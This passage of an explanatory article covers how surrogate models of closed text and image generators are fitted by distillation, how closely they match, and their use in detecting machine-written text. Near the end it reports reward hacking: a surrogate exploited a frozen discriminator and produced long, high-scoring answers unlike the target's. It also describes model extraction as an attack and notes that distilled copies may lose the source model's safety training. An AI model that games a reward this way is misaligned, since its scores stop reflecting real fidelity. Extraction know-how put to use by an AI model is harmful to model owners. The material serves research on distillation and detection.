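# Surrogate models of black-box generators: how they are fitted, how far they match, and what they reveal

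## What a surrogate of a hidden generator is

A surrogate model is a model that someone runs on their own machines in place of another model, the target, whose internals they cannot inspect. When the target is a generator, a system that produces text or images on request, its owner often offers only black-box access, in which customers send prompts and receive outputs while the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) stay on the owner's servers. With a surrogate, customers can inspect its internals, score texts with it, or run it without relying on the owner, on the assumption that what holds for the surrogate also holds for the target.

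Security researchers use the word "surrogate" narrowly. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who queries a target a limited number of times and trains a surrogate on the answers until it reproduces the target's input-output behaviour. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) use the word more widely in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They tested how well measurements on existing open models predict the same measurements on closed ones, without training any model to imitate another. The wider sense is more useful because we need to know how well a surrogate matches its target whether or not it was fitted to it. Papers on model compression call the target the teacher and the surrogate the student, and security papers call the target the victim.

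### A generator as a probability distribution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the target gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80, "Sydney" 0.15 and "Melbourne" 0.05. (A real model spreads some probability over tens of thousands of other tokens.) The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

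P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For each prompt, the generator defines a probability distribution over outputs, and any one answer is a single draw from it. The same is true of an image generator, except that its outputs are pictures instead of texts.

Because these products become tiny, people work with log-probabilities, which are added rather than multiplied. In natural logarithms, "Canberra" has a log-probability of −0.22 and "Melbourne" −3.00. A customer who sees only text has to estimate such numbers by counting. A thousand requests would estimate Melbourne's probability of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.007, whereas an interface that returns log-probabilities provides it in one call. Counting doesn't work for a whole paragraph, because the same paragraph will almost never come back twice. A local language model can assign a probability to any text,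 which is one of the main reasons to want one.

Sampling temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature T, each probability becomes proportional to P(y)^(1/T), so at T = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities. In the example, Canberra's share rises from 0.80 to 0.96 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.59 at T = 2. Because outputs collected at different temperatures come from different distributions, a surrogate fitted to them reflects the temperature as well as the model.

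### What interfaces return in late 2026

Someone with a generator's weights can read every internal state and compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if a weight or an input changed. Chlenski and colleagues describe closed interfaces, by contrast, as offering at best the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, and many offer only text.

Even two log-probabilities reveal something about a language model's internal state. The log-probability of token t equals z·u_t − C, where z is the model's final internal vector, u_t is a fixed vector for that token, and C is the same for all tokens. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes C and leaves the log-odds, which are an exact linear function of z. For Canberra against Sydney, the log-odds are 1.67. A customer who receives only text doesn't get this measurement.

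The large American providers have mostly stopped offering log-probabilities on their newest models. At OpenAI, access depends on whether the model is using reasoning, the text it writes for itself before it answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 3 September 2026 rules out log-probabilities and custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to the models up to GPT-6.1, tells developers to drop both settings unless they have switched reasoning off. Developers cannot switch it off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that those three still return log-probabilities when reasoning is off.

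Access to log-probabilities was less consistent in the GPT-5 generation. Chlenski and colleagues left it out of their experiments, saying it exposes none, but users in the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got some from later releases. In one user's survey, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives crashed on all but GPT-5.1.

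Google also restricted access to log-probabilities within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked the day before were now refused. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

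According to xAI's *Chat Completions* reference, older Grok models can return up to eight candidate tokens per position, but grok-4.20 and newer models silently ignore the request. Chlenski and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models don't expose log-probabilities either. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents a layer for running software written for OpenAI's interface, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

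Customers have also lost some control over sampling. Through that same layer, Claude models from version 4.7 on reject temperatures below 1 and lower anything above 1 to 1, so every sample is drawn at temperature 1. They also accept only 0.99 for top-p, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. The rarest continuations therefore never appear in the output, however many samples an outsider buys.

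Reasoning complicates the picture further. If a model first writes hidden reasoning r and then an answer y, the probability of the answer given the prompt is a sum over every line of reasoning the model might have taken:

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r), summed over all r

A log-probability for the visible answer would give only the last factor, and only for the r that occurred. Providers differ in how much of r they show. DeepSeek's interface returns the chain of thought alongside the answer in thinking mode, which is on by default, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation. Most companies with reasoning models obscure the full chain, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up.

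### Measuring closeness, and two other tools

Suppose a surrogate Q answers the Australian prompt with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 where the target P has 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Researchers call the remaining difference the distribution gap, and they call work to shrink it distribution alignment, a term that has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values. The commonest measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

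KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)], summed over all outputs y

KL(P‖Q) is the average extra log-loss from predicting P's outputs with Q's probabilities. Here it is 0.092. With the two models swapped it is 0.105, so the order matters. If Q gives zero probability to something P can produce, KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.20 in the example. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

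The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector separates machine-written texts from human-written ones. The detector scores each text for how machine-like it looks, and the AUROC is the chance that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, a detector with a high AUROC can still flag too many human-written texts at the cut-off someone uses.

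LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a method for fine-tuning a large model with few trainable parameters. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million parameters, a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A small laboratory can therefore adapt a large open model.

### Where the idea came from

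Owners copied their own models before outsiders did. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean wanted small networks that needed little computation to run. They trained the small network on the large one's full output probabilities, flattened by a high temperature, because the relative probabilities of the wrong answers indicate, for example, whether a handwritten 2 looks slightly like a 3 or slightly like a 7. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities.

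That method needs the teacher's probabilities. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, found that the teacher's text was enough for machine translation. They had the teacher translate the training sentences, then trained the student on the translations as if people had written them. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. They too owned the teacher, but their method also works through an interface that returns only text.

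Security researchers study model copying as an attack. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2016) attacked commercial prediction services, including Amazon's. Their simplest case was logistic regression, which turns d input features into a probability p through log [p / (1 − p)] = w·x + b. Each query whose answer includes p yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen queries recover the model exactly. Withholding p meant the attack required more queries but didn't stop it. Nobody can solve for a modern generator this way, and Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical at billions of parameters, so outsiders usually imitate the generator's behaviour instead.

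In 2023, surrogates gained another use in detecting machine-written text. Eric Mitchell and colleagues observed in *DetectGPT* that a passage written by a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's log-probability, so small rewordings lower the log-probability more than they would for human prose. The test needs log-probabilities from the suspected model. When these were unavailable, the researchers scored the passage with a different model, and detection generally got worse. This substitute had not been fitted to the target model, and fitting it was the natural next step.

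### Scores, explanations and abilities

People build or borrow a surrogate for one of three purposes. A detector uses the surrogate's scores, which are the probabilities it assigns to given texts. An auditor wants explanations, such as which sentence of a prompt or which internal features led to an answer. A developer who wants a cheaper or independent product needs the surrogate to have the target's abilities, such as writing code or solving problems as the target would.

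A surrogate that exactly matched the target's output distribution on every prompt would reproduce the target's scores, its abilities and the effects of changing a prompt, though its internal workings could still differ. Real surrogates are approximate, and how much an error matters can depend on what the surrogate is used for.

A surrogate that matches its target's abilities may not match its scores, the log-probabilities it assigns to text. If the total variation between two models over whole answers is 0.01, their pass rates on any test of those answers differ by at most one percentage point. Yet a passage that the target would produce once in a billion attempts and the surrogate once in a trillion adds almost nothing to total variation, while its two log-probabilities differ by 6.9. Detectors have to score human writing, which lies largely in such unlikely regions. Equal skill alone is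 even weaker evidence that scores match, since two models can solve the same problems in quite different words. Conversely, a surrogate may predict nearly every token of the target's worked solutions and still fail at the deciding step when it has to write the solution itself.

Similar answers from two models don't establish that the models reached them for the same reasons. Chlenski and colleagues tested this directly by giving eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleting one sentence at a time, and recording how the log-odds of the answer changed. They measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit from the other's explains. Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. With an open surrogate and a closed target, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. Two models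 can give the same answer even if one relies on the passage and the other on what it learned in training, but deleting sentences may then affect them differently. The study used off-the-shelf models on a task with two possible answers, so it doesn't show how much fitting a surrogate to its target would improve agreement.

A surrogate can also acquire the target's abilities without its restraints. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models distilled for coding can keep strong skills while learning little, if any, of the source model's safety training. The brief offers no experiment for this, but a surrogate trained only on solved programming tasks sees no examples of refusal. It could program very well and still be a poor guide to what the target would refuse to do. Fidelity, meaning agreement with the target on a stated measurement, therefore has to be distinguished from the surrogate's own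 skill.

The word "attribution" also needs care, because researchers use it for three unrelated tasks. If the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" appears on a website, source attribution is the task of identifying which generator, if any, produced it. Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a known generator's training set influenced the sentence. Input attribution estimates how much each part of the prompt mattered, for instance by deleting the word "Australia" and measuring the drop in the log-odds of "Canberra". Chlenski and colleagues measured input attribution.

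## Fitting a surrogate by sampling outputs and fine-tuning

Researchers fit a surrogate by collecting a few thousand of the target's answers and training an open model to predict them. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DALD*, developed this into a method for detecting machine-written text. They wanted a local model whose log-probabilities were close enough to those of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Claude 3 for a detector to use instead. Later work on images and on hallucinations has followed much the same steps.

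### Choosing a base model and prompts

The base model must have downloadable weights, but it can be far smaller than the target. Zeng and colleagues mostly used Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. The surrogate and the target don't need to share a vocabulary, because the target's answers arrive as text, which the surrogate's tokenizer then splits into tokens.

A larger base model doesn't always make a better surrogate. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, fitted surrogates to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and used them to predict which of its answers were wrong. The AUROC was 0.777 with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 base, 0.802 with three billion parameters and 0.780 with eight billion. The researchers suggest that the smallest model lacks capacity and the largest shares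 the overconfidence of big models. The differences are small and come from one set of questions, so they are weak evidence for any ideal size.

The prompts used for training determine where the surrogate is likely to be accurate, because training compares the two models only on those prompts. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, Zeng and colleagues took 5,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, so they didn't have to query the models themselves. For Claude 3, they queried the model with WildChat prompts. Cui and colleagues drew half their prompts from the subject they would test and half from general conversation.

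Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, tested querying the target with the prompts on which it and the surrogate disagreed most. The prompts came from ten categories, including coding, summarising and conflicting instructions. Choosing them by disagreement didn't consistently beat choosing them at random within each category.

### Sampling the right distribution

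Ideally, each answer in the collection is a random draw from the target at temperature 1, but researchers often depart from this. For translation, Kim and Rush (2016) defined their objective as an average over every translation the teacher might produce, then replaced that average with the single most likely translation they could find. The teacher gave this translation an average probability of only 1.3% for German–English and 2.3% for Thai–English. They mentioned random sampling as an alternative but found that the most likely translation worked well. This is a good choice for someone who wants a good translator, but a surrogate trained this way learns to put nearly all its probability on one output, so its log-probabilities stop resembling the target's.

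Sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens the target's distribution, has the same effect in a milder form. Hasan did this to reduce random variation. Cui and colleagues queried the target several times per prompt and kept the ten answers that agreed best with one another, to model its most typical behaviour. Both choices suit a comparison of typical answers but bias a surrogate that has to supply log-probabilities. Anthropic's newer models don't allow low-temperature sampling because they fix the temperature at 1. If the target reasons privately before answering, the surrogate learns the distribution of its final answers, averaged over the hidden reasoning it could produce.

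Zeng and colleagues require samples from the exact model version whose text they want to detect. To obtain text from GPT-4-0613, for example, they filtered WildChat by date. The precaution makes sense because an updated model has a new output distribution. Yet the version hardly mattered for detection in their tests. A surrogate fitted only to GPT-4-0613 still gave AUROCs above 0.97 on text from every other GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 version tested. They infer that closed models have similar distributions. Another possible explanation is that detection only requires the surrogate to learn what chatbot prose has in common, in which case a high detection score is weak evidence that the surrogate closely fits any particular model.

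### The fine-tuning objective

Call the surrogate Q, and let θ stand for the weights that training can change. For each prompt x and sampled answer y in the collection, training adjusts θ to maximise

Σ log Q_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over the tokens t of the answer and then over all the pairs

The surrogate reads the prompt as context, but the sum leaves out the prompt's tokens, a step called masking the prompt. Users wrote the prompts, so without the mask the surrogate would also learn to predict human writing. That would be particularly unhelpful in a detector, which relies on the surrogate predicting machine text better than human text.

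Supervised fine-tuning of a surrogate on the target's text is called sequence-level distillation (SeqKD). *SODA* (2026) describes it as the de facto baseline for distilling models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which return only text. If the target's probabilities were available, the trainer could compare the two models' full distributions at every token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that with text alone, the trainer must replace the target's distribution with a 1 for the token it sampled and a 0 for every other.

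Training on ones and zeros might seem to teach the surrogate to be certain of whatever came up. With enough samples it doesn't. For a given prompt, the average loss over many samples approaches

−Σ P(y) · log Q(y)
= −Σ P(y) · log P(y) + Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]
= H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where the sums run over all possible answers. H(P) is the target's entropy, a measure of how random its answers are, and nothing the surrogate does can change it. Maximising the likelihood of the samples therefore minimises the KL divergence from target to surrogate, and the loss is lowest when Q equals P.

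Suppose the target gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives the same tokens 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The surrogate's average loss is

−(0.7 · log 0.4 + 0.2 · log 0.4 + 0.1 · log 0.2) = 0.986 nats

The surrogate's cross-entropy loss is 0.986 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The target's entropy accounts for 0.802 nats. The remaining 0.184 is the KL divergence, the only part of the loss that training can remove.

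The individual training steps show how the ones and zeros average out. Each step shifts the surrogate's raw scores for the tokens in proportion to the difference between the one-or-zero answer and the surrogate's own probabilities:

| Token the target chose | How often | Push on token 1 | Push on token 2 | Push on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Token 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
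| Token 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Average | | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The average push on each token is exactly the target's probability minus the surrogate's. Someone who could see the target's probabilities would get this push from a single example, but sampled text gives only a noisy estimate of it, so more examples are needed. With few examples and many passes over them, the surrogate can memorise the tokens that happened to be sampled.

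The divergence over whole answers is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the target's answers. Small errors therefore accumulate, which matters a great deal when scoring a passage. A surrogate that was off by 0.184 nats at each of 100 tokens would typically give the target's answers a probability about 100 million times too low.

The average also covers only openings that the target writes, so it includes no examples of how to continue after the surrogate makes a mistake that the target never makes. Methods that train the surrogate on its own answers, including adversarial and preference-based ones, are meant to fill this gap.

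*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) illustrates how much ability plain fine-tuning can fail to transfer. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate a larger Qwen model on competition mathematics. Fine-tuning on the larger model's text raised the small model's average score from 15.6% to 17.3%, while a method that used the larger model's probabilities raised it to 32.8%. The larger model scored 56.5%. However, the method with probabilities also trained the small model on its own answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of using probabilities.

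### Training, sample size and the held-out check

Zeng and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 16 to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-2-7B, which gives about 40 million trainable parameters, or roughly 0.6% of the model. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 and limited texts to 512 tokens for OpenAI's models and 2,048 for Claude. They report that they didn't tune these settings carefully. Training on 5,000 samples took under ten minutes on four NVIDIA A6000 GPUs.

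They also varied the number of samples, with GPT-4 as the target and Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as surrogates. Detection improved quickly and matched the baseline, a detector with an unfitted surrogate, at roughly 500 to 1,000 samples. It levelled off near 2,000, so by this measure 5,000 exchanges were more than enough.

However, the curve tracks the detector's AUROC, which can't exceed 1 and was already around 0.99. More samples may still bring the surrogate's probabilities closer to the target's without visibly changing the curve.

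Cui and colleagues saw their results stabilise even sooner, at about 50 prompts with ten answers each. Such a small sample is easier to justify in their case because the base model predicted almost as well before fitting. With GPT-4 as the target, the AUROC for predicting wrong answers to one set of questions was 0.778 before fitting and 0.808 after it.

Zeng and colleagues also offer a theorem, which says that with enough samples the surrogate's detection score for a passage will be close to the one the target would give. The proof assumes that enough samples bring the surrogate's loss within a small ε of its minimum on almost every passage, and they admit to "taking quite a liberty" there. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. (In the three-token example the bound is 0.303 and the actual value is 0.300.)

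The proof is weakest where it converts total variation into a difference in log-probabilities, because it divides by the smallest probability of any token in the passage. A single token with probability 0.0001 multiplies the possible error by 10,000. Human writing contains many such tokens, and samples from the target provide little information about them. The theorem is a reason to expect a closer surrogate to detect better, but it doesn't show how many samples are enough.

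The last step is to test the surrogate, most simply by computing its average loss on held-out answers from the target. This loss equals H(P) + KL(P‖Q), and outsiders don't know the target's entropy H(P), so they can't work out from the loss alone how far the surrogate is from the target. But they can work out how much closer fine-tuning has brought it. If the loss falls from 0.986 to 0.850, the KL divergence has fallen by about 0.136, whatever the entropy is.

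Hasan held back 1,000 of 5,000 prompts for testing and compared the text of the surrogates' answers with that of the targets'. The targets were two open models with three billion parameters each, one Qwen and one Llama, and each surrogate was a smaller model from the same family. Hasan first measured similarity of meaning by converting the answers into vectors and taking the cosine between them. Fine-tuning raised this similarity from 0.788 to 0.862 for the Qwen surrogate and from 0.814 to 0.874 for the Llama surrogate.

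Hasan then trained classifiers to tell the target's answers from the surrogate's, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For Qwen, one classifier's accuracy fell from 77.8% before fine-tuning to 59.8% after it. For Llama, one classifier's accuracy fell to 49.9% but another's was still 54.5%, so a classifier may detect differences between a surrogate and its target that another misses.

### Fitting an image surrogate

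A diffusion image generator has no next-token probabilities to fit, and computing the probability it gives to a whole image is usually impractical. In *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?*, Bai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still used almost the same method. They collected fewer than 1,000 images from the target and trained LoRA weights on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, in under two GPU hours.

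A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software takes a clean image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The noise level t controls the mixture, with ᾱ_t falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. (Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed encoding of the picture.) The usual training loss is the squared error in the model's estimate of the noise:

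average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

An image surrogate learns to predict the noise in corrupted copies of the target's pictures, rather than the target's next token as a text surrogate does. A text-to-image model also receives a caption.

The squared error is related to the KL divergence because each denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². With suitable weights, the sum of the squared errors over all steps, plus terms that training can't change, is an upper bound on the average of −log Q(x₀). That average again equals H(P) + KL(P‖Q). Lowering the bound generally brings the surrogate closer to the target, but the loss and the divergence need not fall by the same amount. The usual loss also drops the weights, so it tracks the divergence even less closely.

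Bai and colleagues define their training set as images alone, without the prompts that produced them. From such a set, the surrogate can learn what the target's images tend to look like, but not which images the target would make for a particular prompt. This was enough for their detector, which fills in masked parts of an image and checks how well the result matches the original. When they used an openly available model as a stand-in for the hidden target, fine-tuning raised the detector's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.94.

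### Retrieving the target's text instead of training on it

*kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged. It builds a searchable store of text from the target, or from a similar model, and uses this store to correct the surrogate's probabilities one token at a time.

To build the store, they run the collected text through the surrogate. At each position they save a vector h, which is the surrogate's internal representation of the preceding words, together with the token y that came next. To score a new passage, they compute the vector q at each position and find the k stored vectors nearest to it. Each neighbour j gets a weight that shrinks with its distance d from q:

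α_j = exp(−d(q, h_j) / τ) / Σ exp(−d(q, h_l) / τ), summed over the k neighbours l

Here τ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest neighbours. The retrieved probability of a token v is the total weight of the neighbours that v followed:

P_kNN(v) = Σ α_j, summed over the neighbours j with y_j = v

The corrected probability mixes this with the surrogate's own:

Q̂(v) = λ · Q(v) + (1 − λ) · P_kNN(v)

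Suppose again that the surrogate gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the target gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The search finds five equally distant neighbours. The first token follows four of them and the second follows one, so the retrieved probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With λ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the KL divergence from the target falls from 0.184 to 0.027. Retrieval alone would have given the third token zero probability, making the divergence infinite.

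Wong and colleagues use an upper bound on the retrieval error to adjust k, τ and λ at every token. They rely more on retrieval when the neighbours are close and the weight is spread across many of them. The bound helps in choosing the settings but is far too loose to guarantee anything about the error. For a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and 1,024 equally weighted neighbours, one of its terms exceeds 5,000 at 95% confidence, while the distance being bounded cannot exceed 2.

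They tested the method on text from eight closed models, using a store of GPT-4 answers from WildChat. They added it to two existing detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | No fitting | With DALD's surrogate | With kNNProxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.893 | 0.923 | 0.954 |
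| Binoculars | 0.974 | 0.866 | 0.990 |

The comparison with DALD doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because DALD's surrogate was a Llama-2-7B model and kNNProxy used a pair of Falcon-7B models. The base model can affect the score a lot. In a separate test, kNNProxy averaged 0.836 with Falcon-7B and 0.953 with Falcon-7B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. The fairest comparison in the table is the gain for Binoculars from 0.974 to 0.990, because both scores used the same Falcon pair.

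Retrieval helped more on a harder benchmark that includes paraphrased and deliberately altered text. It raised Binoculars' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.737 to 0.906 when the store held one model's text and the test passages came from other models. When the store and the test passages differed in topic instead, it raised the score from 0.774 to 0.909.

Surprisingly, the AUROC on passages from Claude 3 Sonnet was higher with a store of GPT-4 text (0.966) than with a store of Claude text (0.916). Wong and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of text from stronger models. As with DALD's results across GPT versions, a detector can evidently improve even when its surrogate does not closely match the model it is meant to imitate.

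The method needs no training and no further queries once the store exists, and Wong and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single A6000. But it needs a large store. In one test, the AUROC rose from 0.879 with 10,000 entries to 0.943 with six million. Falcon-7B's internal vectors have 4,544 components, so six million of them would take up about 55 gigabytes uncompressed at 16-bit precision, while DALD's LoRA weights would need about 80 megabytes. Every token in a passage also requires its own search. When the target changes, however, the user can add its new text to the store without retraining.

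## Fitting a surrogate on its own answers

Because fine-tuning covers only openings that the target wrote, a surrogate's answers tend to get worse once it has to continue from its own mistakes. Researchers call this loss of quality exposure bias. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define it through the surrogate's next-token divergence from the target:

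exposure bias = (average divergence on openings the surrogate wrote) − (average divergence on openings the target wrote)

Suppose a surrogate has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers. On average, about half a token falls at or after the first mistake in a 10-token answer, and about 37 tokens do in a 100-token answer. While mistakes are rare, this number grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, and *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves a worst-case bound of that form.

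Real surrogates often recover from their own errors. Wang and colleagues distinguish "bridges", where the next token must be exact (a plus sign in a derivation), from "gardens", where several would do ("excellent" or "great"). They trained students on a mixture of the teacher's full probabilities and single sampled tokens. The mixture fitted the teacher worse on the teacher's own openings than full probabilities alone did. But it reduced exposure bias by more than enough to compensate, and the students did better on benchmarks, so a closer fit to the teacher's text doesn't guarantee better writing.

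The usual remedy is to train the model on its own output, an idea that *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) traces to research on imitation learning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Closed interfaces don't provide the teacher's probabilities for text it didn't write, so outsiders need a substitute that they can compute from text alone.

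### Covering the target's modes or settling on some

Fine-tuning a surrogate Q on text from the target P minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(P‖Q). Training the surrogate on its own answers usually minimises the reverse, KL(Q‖P). The forward divergence is an average over the target's text and the reverse is an average over the surrogate's, so they penalise different errors.

Suppose the target answers a question with a list 49.5% of the time, with prose 49.5% of the time, and with a garbled mixture of the two 1% of the time. A small surrogate can't keep the two formats apart. It can either spread its probability evenly over all three outcomes or settle on lists, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01:

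| Surrogate | Forward, KL(P‖Q) | Reverse, KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Settles on lists | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward direction favours the surrogate that covers both of the target's modes, even though a third of its answers are garbled. The reverse direction favours the surrogate that almost never writes prose but nearly always gives an answer the target might have given. Researchers call the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking.

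*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows both behaviours in a toy experiment. The teacher was a mixture of Gaussians over the numbers 0 to 9, and the student was a single Gaussian fitted only to the teacher's samples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the samples (SeqKD) spread the student over all ten numbers. The paper's method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), concentrated the student on a part of the teacher's distribution that a single Gaussian could represent.

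The choice of direction matters only when the surrogate falls short of the target. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, point out that both directions have the same optimum, Q = P, and give nearly the same training steps close to it. They also prove that a language model trained to convergence in the forward direction has more entropy than its teacher, on average by exactly the remaining divergence. If the remaining divergence is 0.1 nats per token, the student's entropy on the training data is 0.1 nats per token higher than the teacher's. The reverse direction usually lowers entropy, though not when the teacher is very hard to imitate.

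They also separated the effect of the KL direction from that of the text's source by training a small Qwen model with all four combinations of the two. The direction affected entropy two to three times as much as the source did, and training on the student's own answers slightly raised entropy. The loss of variety in on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL rather than training on the student's own text.

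### How GAD works

GAD replaces the missing probabilities with a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the target's answers from the surrogate's. Chi and colleagues build the discriminator by adding an output layer to a copy of the surrogate. This layer gives each answer as a whole a single score.

1. Collect one answer y from the target for each prompt x.
2. Warm up both models for one epoch. The surrogate gets ordinary fine-tuning on the target's answers, while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the surrogate's.
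3. Have the surrogate write eight answers to each prompt, and score them with the discriminator.
4. Update the surrogate to make its higher-scoring answers more likely.
5. Update the discriminator on the new answers, and return to step 3.

The discriminator D learns from pairs through the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard way to fit scores to comparisons. If ŷ is the surrogate's answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss for one pair is

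−log σ(D(x, y) − D(x, ŷ))

With scores of 2.0 for the target's answer and 0.5 for the surrogate's, the loss is 0.20. If the discriminator can't tell them apart and gives equal scores, it is 0.69. The discriminator tries to lower this loss and the surrogate G to raise it, which gives the minimax objective

max over G, min over D: average of −log σ(D(x, y) − D(x, G(x)))

The surrogate can't learn by passing gradients back through its own text, because drawing a token is a discrete choice. GAD instead treats the discriminator's score as a reward and uses a policy-gradient method called GRPO. For each of the eight answers, GRPO computes an advantage

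A_i = (r_i − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

and then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what a perfect discriminator would learn. Its score is

D(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt. So the discriminator would recover, from text alone, the ratio of two probabilities of which the outsider can see only one. Averaged over the surrogate's own answers, this score is −KL(Q‖P) plus a constant, so raising the average reward lowers the reverse KL divergence. That explains the mode-seeking in the toy experiment. In practice the match is loose, since GRPO rescales the rewards and a real discriminator can rely on any feature that separates the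 two sets of answers, such as their length.

The formula also explains why the discriminator has to keep learning. Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fixed surrogate and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps, the surrogate had learned to exploit its scores (reward hacking) and was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that scored well but looked nothing like the target's. A frozen score measures the ratio to an old version of the surrogate, so the surrogate maximises it by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, and nothing corrects the surrogate when it overshoots.

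Updating the discriminator on only the surrogate's latest answers creates a milder problem, because the discriminator can lose its ability to detect mistakes that the surrogate has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues drew half of each discriminator batch from the surrogate's earlier answers, which raised judged scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard GAD.

### GAD's results and the claim of parity

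Chi and colleagues collected about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat to prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They trained five Qwen and Llama students with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then marked both the student's answer (S) and its own (R) out of ten. The score is the average of 100 × S/(S + R), so 50 means parity with GPT-4o.

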